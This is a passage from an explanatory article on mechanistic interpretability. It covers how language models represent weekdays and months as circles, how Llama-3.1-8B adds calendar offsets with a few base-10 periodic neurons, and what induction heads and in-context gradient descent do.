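Engels and colleagues also moved the point towards the centre of the circle and out to twice its normal radius. Mistral's top answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle identifies the day. However, with only seven possible answers, the top answer has to switch abruptly somewhere, so this experiment can't show whether the model distinguishes different points between Monday and Tuesday.

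### The case for a continuous circle

In the plots from GPT-2, the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a twelve-sided figure, with nothing in between. A continuous circle would also have meaningful positions between these corners, such as Monday evening. In Mistral, a few words fall between them. "Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January.

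Engels and colleagues then gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of 32, the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time as continuous, though their definition of an irreducible feature doesn't require continuity.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provided a second kind of evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer to get one point per day, then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven points. Finally, they moved the activation along this curve in 50 steps and measured how the model's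 probabilities changed.

The probability moved steadily from one day to the next, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Moving the activation in a straight line instead made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes to words that aren't days. On an ideal circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, where the activation only weakly represents any day.

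Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the steered outputs differed from those the model produces on its own. On weekdays, the total was 0.34 for steering along the curve and 0.93 for steering along the straight line. On months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09. Some of the line's larger totals may come from a difference in method, because steering along the curve replaced only the 64 main components of the activation, while steering along the line replaced all of it.

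Distances along the curve also matched distances between the model's natural outputs, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. This shows that the internal circle and the output probabilities have the same shape, but not that the points between the days mean anything, because the smooth curve fills the gaps by construction. Even *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes seven clusters in a rough circle.

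### Why layer 2 and layer 28 give different pictures

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, repeated the steering much earlier in the same model. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". In layer 2, they moved the activation at the weekday token around the circle, and they measured the effect at the end of the sentence. Equal steps had very unequal effects. The model's output hardly changed while the activation was near a day, then changed quickly on the way to the next one.

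They also measured sensitivity directly, by calculating how much a tiny change in layer 2 alters the activation in layer 28. Sensitivity dipped at each of the seven days, and these low regions extended inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how much more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

| Model | Changes along the circle | Changes in all directions |
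|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 times | 1.12 times |
| Mistral-7B | 6.68 times | 1.30 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 times | 1.01 times |

In the two newer models, the contrast is large along the circle but small when averaged over all directions. It is barely present in GPT-2 XL.

The number of layers left after the intervention explains much of the difference from the smooth steering. After layer 28, only a few layers remain, and they turn the activation into logits fairly directly. A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday then gives both days similar logits, whether or not the model uses such points itself. After layer 2, nearly the whole network still processes the change, and each layer can shrink some differences and enlarge others.

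Even a slight pull towards the nearer day adds up quickly when every layer repeats it. Suppose a point is a fraction x of the way from Monday to Tuesday, and each layer moves it to 3x² − 2x³. A point at 40% moves to 35% after one layer, 10% after four and 0.2% after six. A point at 60% moves to 99.8% after six. A smooth change in the input from Monday to Tuesday therefore becomes an abrupt switch between the two days. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in Llama. When they steered in layer 2 and measured the response in every later layer, the difference between the days and the gaps between them grew with depth.

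The two experiments also steer different things. The weekday token in layer 2 holds the day in the question, while the last token in layer 28 holds the answer. Gupta and colleagues tested both places with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. Steering the weekday token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering the last token did not work until layer 18 and succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31. The response was step-like at the weekday token in layer 2 and smooth at the last token in layer 28. So the smooth result is real, but it concerns an answer that the model has nearly finished producing.

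### Are the steps special to weekdays?

Similar steps appear for many inputs that aren't about calendars. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually mixed the activations of two prompts after the first layer. When the prompts were unrelated to each other, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and didn't appear in models with random weights. Mixing after layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave a smoother curve, which fits the explanation from depth.

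In a half-billion-parameter model, very similar prompts gave an almost straight line, as a continuous feature should. But the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger models, so a step between Monday and Tuesday in an 8-billion-parameter model might also appear for a continuous quantity. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Running the same test on colours would show whether steps distinguish discrete concepts from continuous ones.

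The flat regions may exist because the network corrects small errors. Models probably store more features than they have dimensions, so features interfere slightly with one another, and a network has to suppress this noise to calculate with them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this idea in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They pushed activations along meaningful directions, such as gender or wealth, and along mixtures of two such directions. By their fitted formula, a push along an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than a push along a single direction to have the same effect, while for random directions there is almost no difference. The effect is small, but it has the sign that error correction predicts.

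### Looking for inputs that fill the gaps

The better evidence for seven separate states comes from inputs that should fall between days. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences like "It was 9 pm on Monday" with 22 different hours. If the angle recorded the time of the week, 24 hours would span the whole gap between two days, about 51° if the days are evenly spaced, and a time just before midnight would move the point almost 26° from its usual place.

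The largest shift was 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Early hours moved the point towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found in Mistral, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Llama does store the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

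A steering experiment tested whether the small shifts matter. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size outside the circle, along the direction that separates late from early, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is strong evidence that the angle doesn't encode the time of day in Llama.

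Uncertainty about the day did not clearly place activations in the gaps between days. With a sentence like "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre, rather than to the midpoint between them. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 radii when the sentence was certain to 0.43 when it favoured neither day. As the wording changed to favour the other day, most activations lined up with that day and moved outwards again. For neighbouring days, the activations in line with each day were too close together to separate cleanly.

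Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 snippets of web text that ended in a weekday. The points for a single day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 radii, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so the points seemed to fill the gaps between days. The researchers then replaced the weekday in each snippet with each of the other six, and found that the preceding text shifts all seven days together without rotating them. After they subtracted this shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the points formed seven clear clusters.

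This test covers only the names of the days, so it leaves out words like "weekend", which lies between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. That position doesn't require a continuous scale, because "weekend" occurs in similar contexts to both days, and the statistics of surrounding words can place it between them as an eighth separate point. For Llama, the evidence favours separate states over a continuous circle, and the time-of-day results are stronger evidence than the steps.

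### Does rotation need a continuous circle?

Rotation works on separate points. Turning a circle of seven days by two sevenths of a turn moves Monday to Wednesday, Saturday to Monday, and each remaining day exactly onto another day. The toy networks were trained only on whole numbers, which are also separate points.

A network can add by rotation and still give wrong answers for inputs between whole numbers. For example, the Clock formula can be applied to 3.5 + 4 using the five frequencies of the modulo-113 network, with 3.5 placed at the corresponding angle on each circle. A sensible continuous adder would score 7 and 8 highest, because they are the whole numbers closest to 7.5. With equal weight for each frequency, 7 and 8 both score 2.42, but 24 scores 2.56. The same formula gives the correct answer to any whole-number sum the full score of 5. Researchers who steered such a network between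 3 and 4 would see erratic behaviour and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't add by rotation.

Flat regions around the days could even help a model that rotates. If a phrase such as "late on Monday" shifts the angle by 6°, correcting the shift before the calculation would keep it out of the answer.

But separate states are just as compatible with a lookup table, in which the model has learned the answer for each combination of a day and a number of days. Smooth steering near the output can't distinguish rotation from a lookup table, since it would look the same however the model had found the answer. A more useful experiment would shift the day's angle slightly just before the model combines it with the number of days. If the model uses rotation, the angle of the answer should shift too, but with a lookup table it should stay the same until the nearest day changes.

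Such an experiment needs a circle at the place where the calculation happens. Engels and colleagues found a circle for the answer in layer 25 of Mistral. After they subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of days could each explain separately, the remainder formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. They suggested that the late MLPs might be running the Clock or the Pizza, but Mistral may already have worked out the answer by layer 25. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found a circle for the day or month in the question at its own token, but none at the last token in layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs.

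## How does Llama-3.1-8B work out the month six months after August?

Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues traced this calculation and found that the model uses the same small set of neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Months repeat every 12, but the features that do the adding have periods that fit base 10.

### What toy networks predict

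Toy networks trained on addition modulo P typically use a circle that closes after P steps. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes this pattern as robust across studies. For months, P is 12. A model that rotated around this circle would go straight from August to February without first computing 14, just as 8 + 6 gives 2 on a twelve-hour clock.

A toy network can also use faster waves, but each must complete a whole number of turns in 12 months. This allows periods of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 months but rules out 5 and 10. A feature of period 2 therefore fits both rotation and base-10 addition, while features of period 5 or 10 suggest base-10 addition.

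Llama's mistakes are evidence against rotation. Feucht and colleagues asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with offsets of up to two full cycles. The table shows its accuracy by the size of the sum, counting January and Monday as 1.

| Sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| One to two cycles | 68% | 88% | 81% |
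| Two to three cycles | 31% | 25% | 18% |

If Llama found the month by rotating around a circle, a step past December would be like any other step. The decline in accuracy for larger sums doesn't by itself rule out rotation, because larger sums also tend to have larger offsets, which are probably rarer in text. But the decline remains when the offset is 12 months or less. The reported figures imply that Llama gets all of these questions right when the answer falls in the same year, but only about two thirds when it falls in the next.

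### Distributed alignment search

To find where the model combines the month and the offset, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method starts from a proposed calculation and looks for the part of an activation that plays a given role in it. Here the proposal has three variables: the starting month, the offset and the answer. The search for the starting month works as follows:

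1. Take two questions that the model answers correctly, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October".
2. Work out what the first answer should become if only the starting month changes. Two months after October is December.
3. Run the model on the first question, but exchange part of its activation at one layer for the corresponding part from the second question.
4. Adjust which part is exchanged, leaving the model's weights alone, until the answer is December as often as possible across thousands of such pairs.
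5. Test the result on new pairs.

The exchanged part consists of the activation's coordinates along k perpendicular directions. If R is the matrix with these directions as columns, h₁ the activation in the first run and h₂ the activation in the second, the new activation is

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁).

Everything outside the k directions keeps its value from the first run. The researchers used 3,584 pairs for training and 512 for testing, and ran a separate search for each task, variable and layer. The best searches used 8 of the 4,096 directions for months and weekdays, and 14 to 16 for hours and sums.

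A search for directions that change the model's answer can sometimes find ones that work by a route the model doesn't normally use. Such directions could still work on new pairs, so it helps that the researchers later used the same directions for exchanges between tasks, which the search had not optimised for.

### Where the month and the offset meet

The MLP of layer 18 combines the month and the offset at the last token of the prompt. The offset reaches that token at about layer 15 and the month a few layers later. The table shows how often an exchange gave the predicted answer on new pairs. The inputs were exchanged just before that MLP, and the answer just after it.

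| Task | Starting point (before) | Offset (before) | Answer (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Before the MLP, the researchers could change the month without changing the offset. After the MLP, their success rate at this fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now swap the answer as a whole.

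Ordinary sums are less clear-cut, because the two numbers are already hard to separate before the MLP. The model may have partly combined them by then. Attention heads may also write both numbers into the same directions, as in a Pizza network, in which case no exchange could replace one number without changing the other.

Feucht and colleagues looked at the last token for circles of months or weekdays like those Engels and colleagues discovered, but could not reliably find one until layers 22–25, well after the model had combined the inputs. Their probe searched only the five directions in which the activations vary most, so it could have missed a faint circle in layer 18. Experiments that move sums between tasks give better evidence of what that layer contains.

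### Does layer 18 hold 14 or February?

Two months after January and six months after September are both March. If the model rotates around a circle of 12 months, both questions should lead to the same point, but if it adds the numbers, they should lead to 3 (1 + 2) and 15 (9 + 6).

Feucht and colleagues used the directions they had found for both tasks to copy the answer's coordinates from months questions into prompts such as "a+b=". The model often printed the sum as a number, and it printed different numbers for questions with the same answer month. Copying from "six months after August" produced 14, the sum of 8 (for August) and 6. Across all questions, the model printed the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Copying never made the model more likely to output a month.

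Llama gets some months questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the correct answer is June. Copying activations from the questions it got wrong into an addition prompt recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions. So in many of these failures, the model adds correctly but makes a mistake when it converts the sum into a month.

Copying in the opposite direction supports this. When the researchers copied the coordinates of the answer to "6+8=" into a months question, the model answered February. Such copying gave the right answer at least 40% of the time on each calendar task, and for months it was about as accurate as the model normally is. It also failed more often for larger sums, much as the model normally does. The sums came from ordinary addition, which Llama does well, so the errors likely come from converting them to calendar answers.

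Copying the sum from "six months after August" made 114 more likely as well as 14, and sometimes 114 was the more likely of the two. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds digit in calendar questions because the sums are always small. The periods they found in ordinary sums are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on each of these circles. To tell them apart in ordinary addition, the model must use something else, such as a line or a longer period. The probes stopped at period 150, so they could not have found the period of about 200 that appears in GPT-J's neurons.

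### Steering months with circles learned from sums

Feucht and colleagues next tested whether calendar questions use the same Fourier features as sums. For each period from 1 to 150, they trained a pair of linear probes on ordinary sums to predict the sine and cosine of a + b from the last token. The fit was clearest for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. It was also strong for longer periods, but particular periods stood out less, and they chose 50 and 100 partly because these suit base 10. When they applied the probes to months, weekdays and hours in layer 18, the same circles appeared.

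They then used the probes to change the sum. "Four months after March" has the sum 7. To turn it into 6, they moved the activation on each circle to the angle 2π·6/T, where T is the circle's period, and expected the answer to change from July to June. Averaged over the prompts, such edits shifted the probabilities to the intended month, weekday or hour. The probes were not trained on calendar questions, so this is good evidence that the tasks share features that affect the answer.

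However, the researchers had to make each circle's radius 10 times its natural size. If the circles alone determined the answer, changing the angle should have been enough. Feucht and colleagues say the features may not fully override what later layers compute. The model could hold a second copy of the sum elsewhere, or later layers could use the original month and offset again. The probes may also contribute, because a direction that predicts a sine well need not be the one later layers read. Levy and Geva needed a similarly large edit, a factor of 19, to change single digits.

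Steering also worked better on some prompts than on others. It succeeded for most targets on "Seven months after January" but mostly failed on "Three months after January". Goodfire's post about the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the steering story "compelling, but incomplete". The exchanges between prompts are stronger evidence in that they use activations of natural size.

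Copying from weekday questions into addition prompts gave numbers that were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5. But when steering, the researchers got the most consistent results by calling Saturday 0. They describe this as messy and do not claim to understand it. The two numberings may agree, though. If Monday is 5, the days from Saturday to the following Friday are 10 to 16, which have the same positions as 0 to 6 on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, the only ones used to steer weekdays.

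### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons that do the adding, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each layer-18 MLP neuron's output direction lies along the directions they had found for the answer. The score is 1 if all of it does and 0 if none does, and a random direction would score about 0.06. They set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons for ordinary sums, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. The same threshold left 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28.

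The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls as the sum grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron writes to the circle with the same period. Neurons with different periods write in perpendicular directions, so writing to one circle doesn't change the others.

The researchers then set these neurons' activations to zero, or kept them and set all others in that MLP to zero. The table covers offsets of up to one cycle.

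| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 86% | 24% |

Removing the 28 neurons was likely to do some damage, since the researchers picked neurons that write to directions known to control the answer. The more informative result is that the other 99.8% of the MLP's neurons contribute so little to these tasks. The model still answers half of the hours questions without the 28, so they are not the whole mechanism. The drop from 95% to 86% on sums comes mostly from problems where both numbers are large, so the threshold probably left out neurons with long periods.

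Two of the neurons have period 2. One fires when an even number and an odd number are added, and the other when both numbers are even. Removing just these two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This fits the idea that neurons with longer periods give an approximate answer and those with short periods make it more precise.

### How a gated neuron can multiply

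Each of Llama's gated neurons multiplies two weighted sums, called the gate and up projections, after passing the gate through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task, one projection depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. For example, one neuron with period 5 has a gate that responds when the hour is a multiple of 5 and an up projection that responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5.

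This arrangement suits the Clock algorithm. Suppose one projection is a wave that peaks when the first number is p, and the other is a wave that peaks when the second number is q. Ignoring the effect of SiLU, their product is

cos(w(a−p)) · cos(w(b−q)) = ½cos(w(a+b−p−q)) + ½cos(w(a−b−p+q)).

The first term is a wave that depends on the sum of the numbers, as the Clock requires, and the second depends on their difference. If each neuron writes towards the position p + q, and the peaks are suitably spread, the sum terms reinforce one another and the difference terms cancel. The neuron in the example would then write towards 1 on the circle of period 5.

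Feucht and colleagues found that neurons work together in groups. They drew each neuron's output as an arrow on its circle, scaled by its activation, and added the arrows. For "four hours after 18:00", the combined arrows encode the correct answer, 22, on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20. The table shows the angles this calculation should involve.

| Period | 18 | 4 | Total | Remainder of 22 |
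|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504° = 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432° = 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396° = 36° | 2 |

The arrows don't have to be exact, because neighbouring remainders are far apart on the short circles. On the circle of period 5, where six neurons do the computation, they are 72° apart. The four circles together narrow the answer to 2, 22, 42 and so on. The circle of period 50 can separate 2 from 22, because they are 144° apart on it.

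### Is this the missing step?

In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that turns features of two numbers into features of their sum. The Llama study locates most of that operation in a few neurons and identifies components that can multiply the two inputs. The prediction from toy models was wrong about the period, because Llama doesn't add modulo 12. It was closer to the truth about the method, because Llama's neurons do appear to solve several small modular additions in parallel, with moduli taken from base 10.

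The study doesn't establish that the neurons follow the Clock's formula. Feucht and colleagues plotted and grouped the neurons' responses, whereas Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the neurons in their toy network with fitted formulas and checked that the network still worked. A neuron that responds to particular remainders of the hour and the offset could be multiplying two smooth waves or following one of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe. The neuron that fires only when both numbers are even looks more like it follows a rule, since a product of waves would respond the same way to two odd numbers as to two even ones.

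This layer is unlikely to use a simple lookup table, because giving every pair of last digits its own neuron would take 100 neurons and the whole set has only 28. Different pairs must therefore share neurons, which might follow either waves or a few broad rules.

The gate and up projections also have clearly separate roles only in the calendar tasks. For ordinary sums, all 28 neurons read both numbers with both projections. Researchers have debated the Clock for these sums, where the evidence for a clean multiplication is weakest. A direct test would replace each neuron's activation with a product of two fitted waves and measure how many sums the model still gets right. Even a positive result would not apply to GPT-J, whose neurons have no gates.

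### Other questions and other models

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and only questions that count forwards. They also did not establish how the model turns 14, the sum of 8 for August and 6, into February. The months questions in their experiments have only 35 possible sums, so later layers could have learned which month goes with each. That would fit the steady drop in accuracy as the sums get larger, since larger sums probably appeared less often in the model's training data.

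Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, tested questions in which the model must first work out the offset. For example, if a conference runs from January to March, a period of the same length starting in May ends in July. They separated the last token's activation into parts that depend on one month, on a pair of months, or on all three. In Llama-3.1-8B, the part for the first two months is organised by the interval between them, and removing it does the most damage in layers 15–17. From about layer 18, the model relies on the part that depends on all three months, which is organised by the answer.

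The change occurs at the same depth as the 28 neurons, and Arora and colleagues suggest the two are connected, although they did not examine neurons. They also replaced the interval in questions about months with the corresponding interval from questions about hours. The model still answered about as well, which supports the idea that calendar tasks share mechanisms.

But their measure groups answers modulo 12, so it doesn't test whether layer 18 distinguishes 7 from 19 when both mean July. Copying the three-month part into an ordinary addition prompt would show whether it contains a number or a month.

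A similar order of events appeared in seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, though the change was more gradual in Gemma. This suggests that the sequence of stages is fairly general, but the base-10 circles and the neurons may not be.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, point out that the Llama study didn't test whether a shape found for one quantity really belongs to a related one. To test this for two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B, they removed the directions for related quantities, such as the digits of the two operands. They called a shape inherited unless removing these directions strengthened the evidence for it, and 81% of the shapes were inherited. This standard is demanding for arithmetic, because the operands' digits determine the answer. Inherited shapes also affected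 the output about as often as the others, so the result barely weakens the case that Llama uses its circles.

Juan and colleagues found the clearest sign that the mechanism may not be universal. When they steered answers to arithmetic problems along Fourier features, the intended number became the top prediction in 52% of attempts in Llama-3.1-8B, but in only about 5% in Gemma4-12B-it, which is near chance. Gemma still arranges its answers in a circle by last digit, starting at about layer 35 of 48. It may add with periodic features and then store the result in another form, or it may add in some other way. To find out, researchers would have to look for Gemma's adding neurons in the layers where it combines the two numbers.

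## Which other mechanisms from toy networks have been looked for in large models?

Researchers have also searched pretrained models for two mechanisms of in-context learning, the ability to learn a pattern from a prompt without any change to the model's weights. They found induction heads, which continue repeated text, in language models of every size from two layers upwards. A small network can also perform gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, as it processes a prompt, but there is little evidence that pretrained language models do this.

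### How an induction head works

If the tokens A B have appeared in a text and A appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. For example, after "Mrs Dursley", another "Mrs" makes "Dursley" more likely. Two attention heads in different layers can carry out this rule. A head determines where to attend by comparing a vector from the current position (the query) with a vector from each earlier position (the key).

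1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of B then also contains the information that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A forms a query that matches any position whose previous token was A. The key at B matches.
3. The induction head therefore puts most of its weight on B. It copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the logit of B.

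A single standard attention layer isn't enough, because B's key would contain nothing about the token before it.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, discovered this mechanism in small language models with two attention layers and no MLPs. They gave a model a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually go together could not help. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens. The researchers also multiplied out the heads' weight matrices and found that, as the mechanism requires, the products tended to match each token with copies of itself and to raise the logit of whichever token the head attended to.

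### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Repeated random tokens provide a test that works on any transformer. If a sequence of N tokens appears twice, an ideal induction head at position i in the second copy attends to position i − N + 1, which holds the token that came next the first time. The induction score is the average weight a head puts there:

I = (1/(N−1)) · Σᵢ a(i, i−N+1),

where a(i, j) is the weight from position i to position j, and the sum covers the second copy except for its last token. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this formula with 1,000 tokens. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the scores for eight small open models ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

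Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats of loss, which means the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period, and neither change occurred in the ordinary one-layer model.

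The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning is much stronger for small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They also changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training.

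The researchers ran no ablations on their large models and had only about 15 snapshots from training. Induction heads and better in-context learning appeared together, but some other change could have caused both, such as the model learning more generally to combine heads across layers. The researchers also found heads in a 40-layer model that scored well on the random-token test and did more abstract work. One attended to the matching word in a translation of the same sentence. These examples make a wider role for induction heads plausible but don't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them.

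A high induction score doesn't show which mechanism produces it, because at least two methods give the same attention pattern. Olsson and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 of a second method, in which the earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Clock and Pizza networks similarly start from the same circles but use different algorithms.

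*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests the two-head mechanism more directly in pretrained models by removing eight or nine previous-token heads. The table gives the share of repeated random tokens each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Unchanged | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

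The result for Pythia fits the mechanism well because removing random heads did no harm, whereas in OLMoE it did most of the damage that removing the targeted heads did. All three models also did so badly on the task before any heads were removed that the experiment is little evidence of how reliably they copy ordinary text.

### Do induction heads explain learning from examples?

In-context learning also refers to few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several worked examples of a task and then a new question. This ability differs from predicting late tokens better than early ones, and induction heads matter much less for it.

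*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector represents a task, such as naming a country's capital, and adding it to a model's activations can make the model do the task without useful examples. To find the heads that produce these vectors, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

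Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But function-vector heads usually had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, so an experiment that removes induction heads can easily remove some function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed each kind while keeping the top 2% of the other.

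In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the gap grew with model size. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although this gap shrank with size. The different measures therefore explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies.

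*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in an ordinary transformer, in one that gained layers during training, and in one that applies the same layers repeatedly. The last two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did.

MLPs are also involved in copying. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top induction head from each of its models and, separately, the MLP in the same layer. Removing the MLP damaged copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. An MLP is much larger than one head, so this doesn't show that the MLP does the copying, but it does show that a description of copying with only two attention heads is incomplete.

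Induction heads could still help function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism makes the more complex one easier to learn. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) provides evidence against a strong dependence. It trained models without counting their errors on tokens that induction could predict. These models developed fewer and weaker induction heads but still learned few-shot tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt.

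The copying mechanism found in small models also appears in large models, but it does not explain most in-context learning on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt note that this is evidence against strong versions of universality, the idea that different networks learn the same mechanisms.

### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Linear regression finds weights W that bring Wx close to the answer y for a set of examples. Gradient descent starts with some value of W and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that one linear attention layer can carry out one such step on examples in its prompt. A linear attention layer omits softmax, the function that makes attention weights positive and scales them to add up to 1.

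With N examples, a starting value of W = 0 and a step size of η, one step of gradient descent on the average squared error gives the following prediction for a new input x:

prediction = (η/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

This is also a formula for linear attention. The new input x supplies the query, each example's input xᵢ supplies a key, and the dot product xᵢ · x is the attention weight. The layer multiplies each answer yᵢ by its weight and adds up the results.

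Suppose the prompt contains two examples of the rule y = 2x, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model must predict y at x = 3. With a learning rate of η = 0.2, the first step of gradient descent changes the weight W from 0 to 1, so the prediction is 3. A linear attention layer gives the examples weights of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The weighted sum of their y values is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying it by η/N = 0.1, where N is the number of examples, also gives 3.

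The layer also subtracts its current fit from the examples' answers, which lets the next layer take another step on the error that remains.

| Layer | Answers still to fit, at x = 1 and x = 2 | Added to the prediction | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 |

The predictions approach the correct answer, 6, and match those of gradient descent at every step.

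Von Oswald and colleagues then trained networks on random regression problems to test whether training would produce this solution. It did for a single linear layer. The layer's predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent, even for inputs outside the training range, and its weights matched the constructed ones after a simple rescaling. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps.

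The match depends on some unusual conditions. Each token has to contain both an example's input and its answer, whereas text puts them in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer network with softmax in its first layer learned to copy each pair into one token, much as a previous-token head would, before taking a single step of gradient descent. Networks with softmax attention throughout also behaved like gradient descent, but less closely. The researchers hypothesised that in-context learning in language models arises from similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain only part of it.

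### Do pretrained models learn this way?

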